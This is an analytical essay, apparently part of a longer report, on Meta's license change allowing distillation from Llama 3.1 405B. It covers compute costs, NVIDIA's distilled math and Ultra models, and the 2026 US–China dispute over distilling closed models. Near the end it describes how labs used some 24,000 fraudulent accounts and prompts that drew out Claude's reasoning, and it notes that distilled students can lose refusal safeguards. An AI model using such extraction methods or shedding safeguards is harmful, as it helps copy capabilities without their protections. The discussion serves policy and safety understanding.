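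Meta's self-interest does not make the principle wrong, because startups and universities would gain the same freedom to learn from leading models. Zuckerberg gave a different reason for publishing when he did, telling Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and that he wanted people to understand his values first. If Meta catches up, it will have more to lose from distillation, and its API terms already forbid competitors from distilling the models it sells.

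## How much the permission spread frontier-level capability

To copy the 405B model's abilities, other developers needed its weights or outputs, the technical means to distill them, and legal permission. Meta's license change supplied only the permission, so judging its effect means asking whether each example would have happened under the old training ban. That ban exempted Llama models and their derivatives, so the answer depends mostly on which model the developer trained.

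### The cost of copying and the cost of training

Distillation is far cheaper than training a large model from scratch. By a standard approximation, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to write one token, and about $6N$ to train on one. Suppose a developer has the 405B model write one billion tokens, or a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, and trains an 8B student on them:

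$$\text{writing the answers:}\quad 2\times(405\times10^{9})\times10^{9}\approx 8.1\times10^{20}$$

$$\text{training the student:}\quad 6\times(8\times10^{9})\times10^{9}= 4.8\times10^{19}$$

Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the 405B model, roughly 47,000 times as many as it takes to generate the answers. Training the student model adds 6 percent to the developer's total compute.

This estimate leaves out the prompts, which take about as much compute per token to process as the answers take to generate. It also leaves out discarded answers. A developer who keeps one in four uses four times as much compute for each useful token. The largest omission is the student model's own pretraining. Meta pretrained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which for an 8B model takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than 800 times the compute needed to generate the answers and train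 on them.

A developer avoids that cost by starting from a small model someone else has published. Under the old ban, that model had to be a version of Llama.

### What students learned from the 405B model

Before releasing the 405B model, Meta tested it as a teacher, which required no license permission because the model was its own. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8B and 70B models improved significantly at coding when trained on data from a larger, more capable model. A teacher's text can thus bring a smaller model closer to the teacher. Training the 405B model on its own answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta got around this by checking the generated code with automatic tools and unit tests, then asking the model to fix what failed. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.

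NVIDIA ran the largest public experiment. Its researchers had the 405B model solve the training questions from two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and write similar new ones. According to NVIDIA's *OpenMathInstruct-2* page, the resulting dataset contains 14 million question-solution pairs covering about 600,000 different questions. NVIDIA fine-tuned the 8B and 70B base models on it and compared them with Meta's instruction-tuned versions on tests including AMC and AIME, which are American high-school competitions, and Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

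| Model | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 8B | 51.9 | 9 of 40 | 2 of 30 | 12.7 |
| NVIDIA's 8B student | 67.8 | 16 of 40 | 3 of 30 | 22.0 |
| Meta's 70B | 68.0 | 19 of 40 | 6 of 30 | 19.0 |
| NVIDIA's 70B student | 71.9 | 20 of 40 | 4 of 30 | 23.1 |

The 405B model scored 73.8 on MATH in Meta's tests, so the 8B student closed almost three quarters of the gap to its teacher. The 70B student, which started closer to the teacher, gained much less. Neither student clearly improved on AIME, where a difference of one or two problems could easily be chance. The comparison also favors NVIDIA somewhat, because its students specialized in math while Meta's models were general assistants.

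NVIDIA also checked whether a strong teacher was necessary. It trained the 8B base model on solutions from the 405B model and, separately, on the 8B model's own solutions. Both datasets had the same questions and the same number of solutions for each. Training on the 405B model's solutions led to a score 7.8 points higher on held-out MATH problems. The researchers suspected that the small model more often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which the student then learned.

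Both students were Llama models, so NVIDIA could have trained them even under the old ban. The permission mattered more for the dataset, which NVIDIA published under a license that allows commercial use. Developers have downloaded it more than 50,000 times and are allowed to use it to train models unrelated to Llama, but the download count does not show how many have done so.

Before July 2024, developers who wanted to respect licenses could use other models as teachers, but these were weaker. In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) used Mixtral, a permissively licensed model, to produce 1.8 million math solutions. The best model they trained on these solutions, a fine-tuned 70B Code Llama, scored 50.7 on the MATH benchmark, which was competitive with the best models trained on GPT outputs. They wrote that developers had made little use of open teachers, and that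 a key reason was the gap in mathematical skill between open and closed models.

When Llama 3.1 came out, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that NVIDIA's Nemotron 340B was still the best source of synthetic data for anyone avoiding all license restrictions. In Meta's comparison, Nemotron scored 41.1 on MATH and 73.2 on the coding test HumanEval, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 73.8 and 89.0. The permission therefore gave developers of other models a much better lawful teacher for math and code if they accepted the naming rule, which is the clearest case of capability that the old ban would have kept from them.

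### Models built from Llama's weights

The permission contributed little to the most capable early model derived from the 405B model. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how NVIDIA turned the 405B model into a 253-billion-parameter model called Ultra. For each layer, NVIDIA trained a set of replacement blocks to imitate the original with less computation. Some had no attention mechanism, the part that relates tokens to one another, and others had a narrower feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. An optimization program then selected one block per layer to get the best quality within limits on speed and memory.

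NVIDIA repaired the assembled model by distillation on 65 billion tokens, followed by ordinary training on another 88 billion. The model then scored 88.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 88.6 for the 405B model. On MATH500, a subset of MATH, it scored 80.4 compared with 69.6. It also responded 1.71 times as fast. NVIDIA then trained Ultra further in reasoning, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it as the most intelligent open model as of April 2025.

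Ultra is a derivative of Llama, so the exemption in the old ban would have covered it. For the examples of step-by-step reasoning, NVIDIA used DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as the teacher. Within a year of Meta's change, the 405B model was no longer the obvious open teacher for reasoning.

Llama was the student in the DeepSeek distilled models that have "Llama" in their names, and the old ban restricted only its use as a teacher, so those models were not a result of the license change. Meta's license had allowed developers to improve Llama with another model's text since Llama 2.

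Other developers kept using closed teachers after Meta offered an open one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. By then the 405B model had been available for months under a license that permitted this use. These teams evidently cared more about a teacher's capability than its license.

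### Whether the permission made misuse easier

Critics of distillation, including Anthropic, worry that student models acquire a teacher's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that the danger multiplies if developers then publish the weights. ASIS quotes a similar warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Anthropic and Kratsios were writing about closed American models, but the concern could also apply to models lawfully trained on Llama outputs, because a training set of only math solutions, even millions of them, contains no examples of refusing a dangerous request.

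Developers can add safety examples to a student model's training data, but this takes deliberate work. Meta found that smaller models needed a larger share of safety data than bigger ones, and that it was harder to make them refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. NVIDIA included 31,426 safety examples in its Llama-Nemotron data, about 0.1 percent of the total. Meta also released Llama Guard 3, which developers can run alongside a student model to screen prompts and answers.

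Defenders of the permission can reply that anyone who wanted to misuse the model would have ignored the license. Such people, they can add, already had the weights and could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Lambert argued more broadly in 2024 that researchers and regulators need open near-frontier models to see where the technology is heading, and that restricting open models before anyone could measure catastrophic risks would do more harm than good.

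A license restrains only people who follow it, so the reply is strong against the claim that the permission directly helped criminals. It is weaker against the claim that the permission helped them indirectly, because a law-abiding developer could publish a capable student model without safeguards and someone else could misuse it. The permission could have increased the number of such models, but they would add much danger only if they were more useful to an attacker than the Llama models Meta had already published.

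Meta's risk tests suggest that the 405B model itself gave attackers little help in 2024. In one study, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experts, attempted simulated cyberattacks, first with only the internet and then with the 405B model as well. The model gave neither experts nor novices a significant advantage. In a second study, teams of two spent six hours planning fictitious chemical or biological attacks, and experts scored the plans. Teams with Llama did not do significantly better than teams with only the internet. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

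None of these tests involved a student trained on the 405B model's outputs. If the 405B model gave attackers no advantage, a student trained only on its outputs probably would not either. But developers can combine several teachers and add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. NVIDIA credits reinforcement learning with making Ultra the best open model for scientific reasoning at its release. Meta's tests are therefore weak evidence about the most capable models that others later built.

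### Open teachers in 2026

By 2026 developers had many stronger open models to use as teachers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the model Meta had compared the 405B with, scores 129.4. Epoch classes Kimi K2.6, Z.ai's GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as having unrestricted open weights, and Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted. Developers still have to read a model's license before training on its outputs, but permission is no longer as rare as it was in July 2024.

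These newer models did not need a larger training run than Meta's. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 15 percent of what Meta used for the 405B model. Better training methods and distillation from stronger models can both explain some of the difference.

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. This change is smaller than the uncertainty in individual scores, so it does not show that the gap is widening. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the leading open model.

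Observers disagree about what the gap means in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. That last claim ignores R1's value for training other models, which NVIDIA had demonstrated. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will not keep up with closed labs in every area.

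The gap between open and closed models cannot measure the effect of Meta's permission. Epoch counts open models regardless of their license terms on outputs, and the leading ones in its May data came from Chinese companies with their own base models. There is more dispute in 2026 over how much those companies learned from closed American models.

### The dispute over distilling closed models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce data for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly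 half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The total number of exchanges across the three companies is close to the 14 million solutions that NVIDIA collected from the 405B model with Meta's permission.

OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month. Its letter to a congressional committee described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from American labs (Defense One, 2026). The US government responded in April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced a bill on 22 April that would publicly list those responsible for such extraction and authorize sanctions against them. The next day Kratsios issued a memo accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, and he promised to work with American companies to identify it (PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI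 models*, 2026).

The memo named no companies, but in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (The New Indian Express, 2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. By mid-October, the US had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

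The two sides also disagree about how much distillation contributed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's figures measure how much copying it detected, but not how much that copying improved the resulting models.

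American companies made their models harder to copy through distillation. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning. In November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that account is right, Z.ai still depended on closed models to train its most ambitious one, despite their terms of service, even though it could lawfully have used many open models instead.
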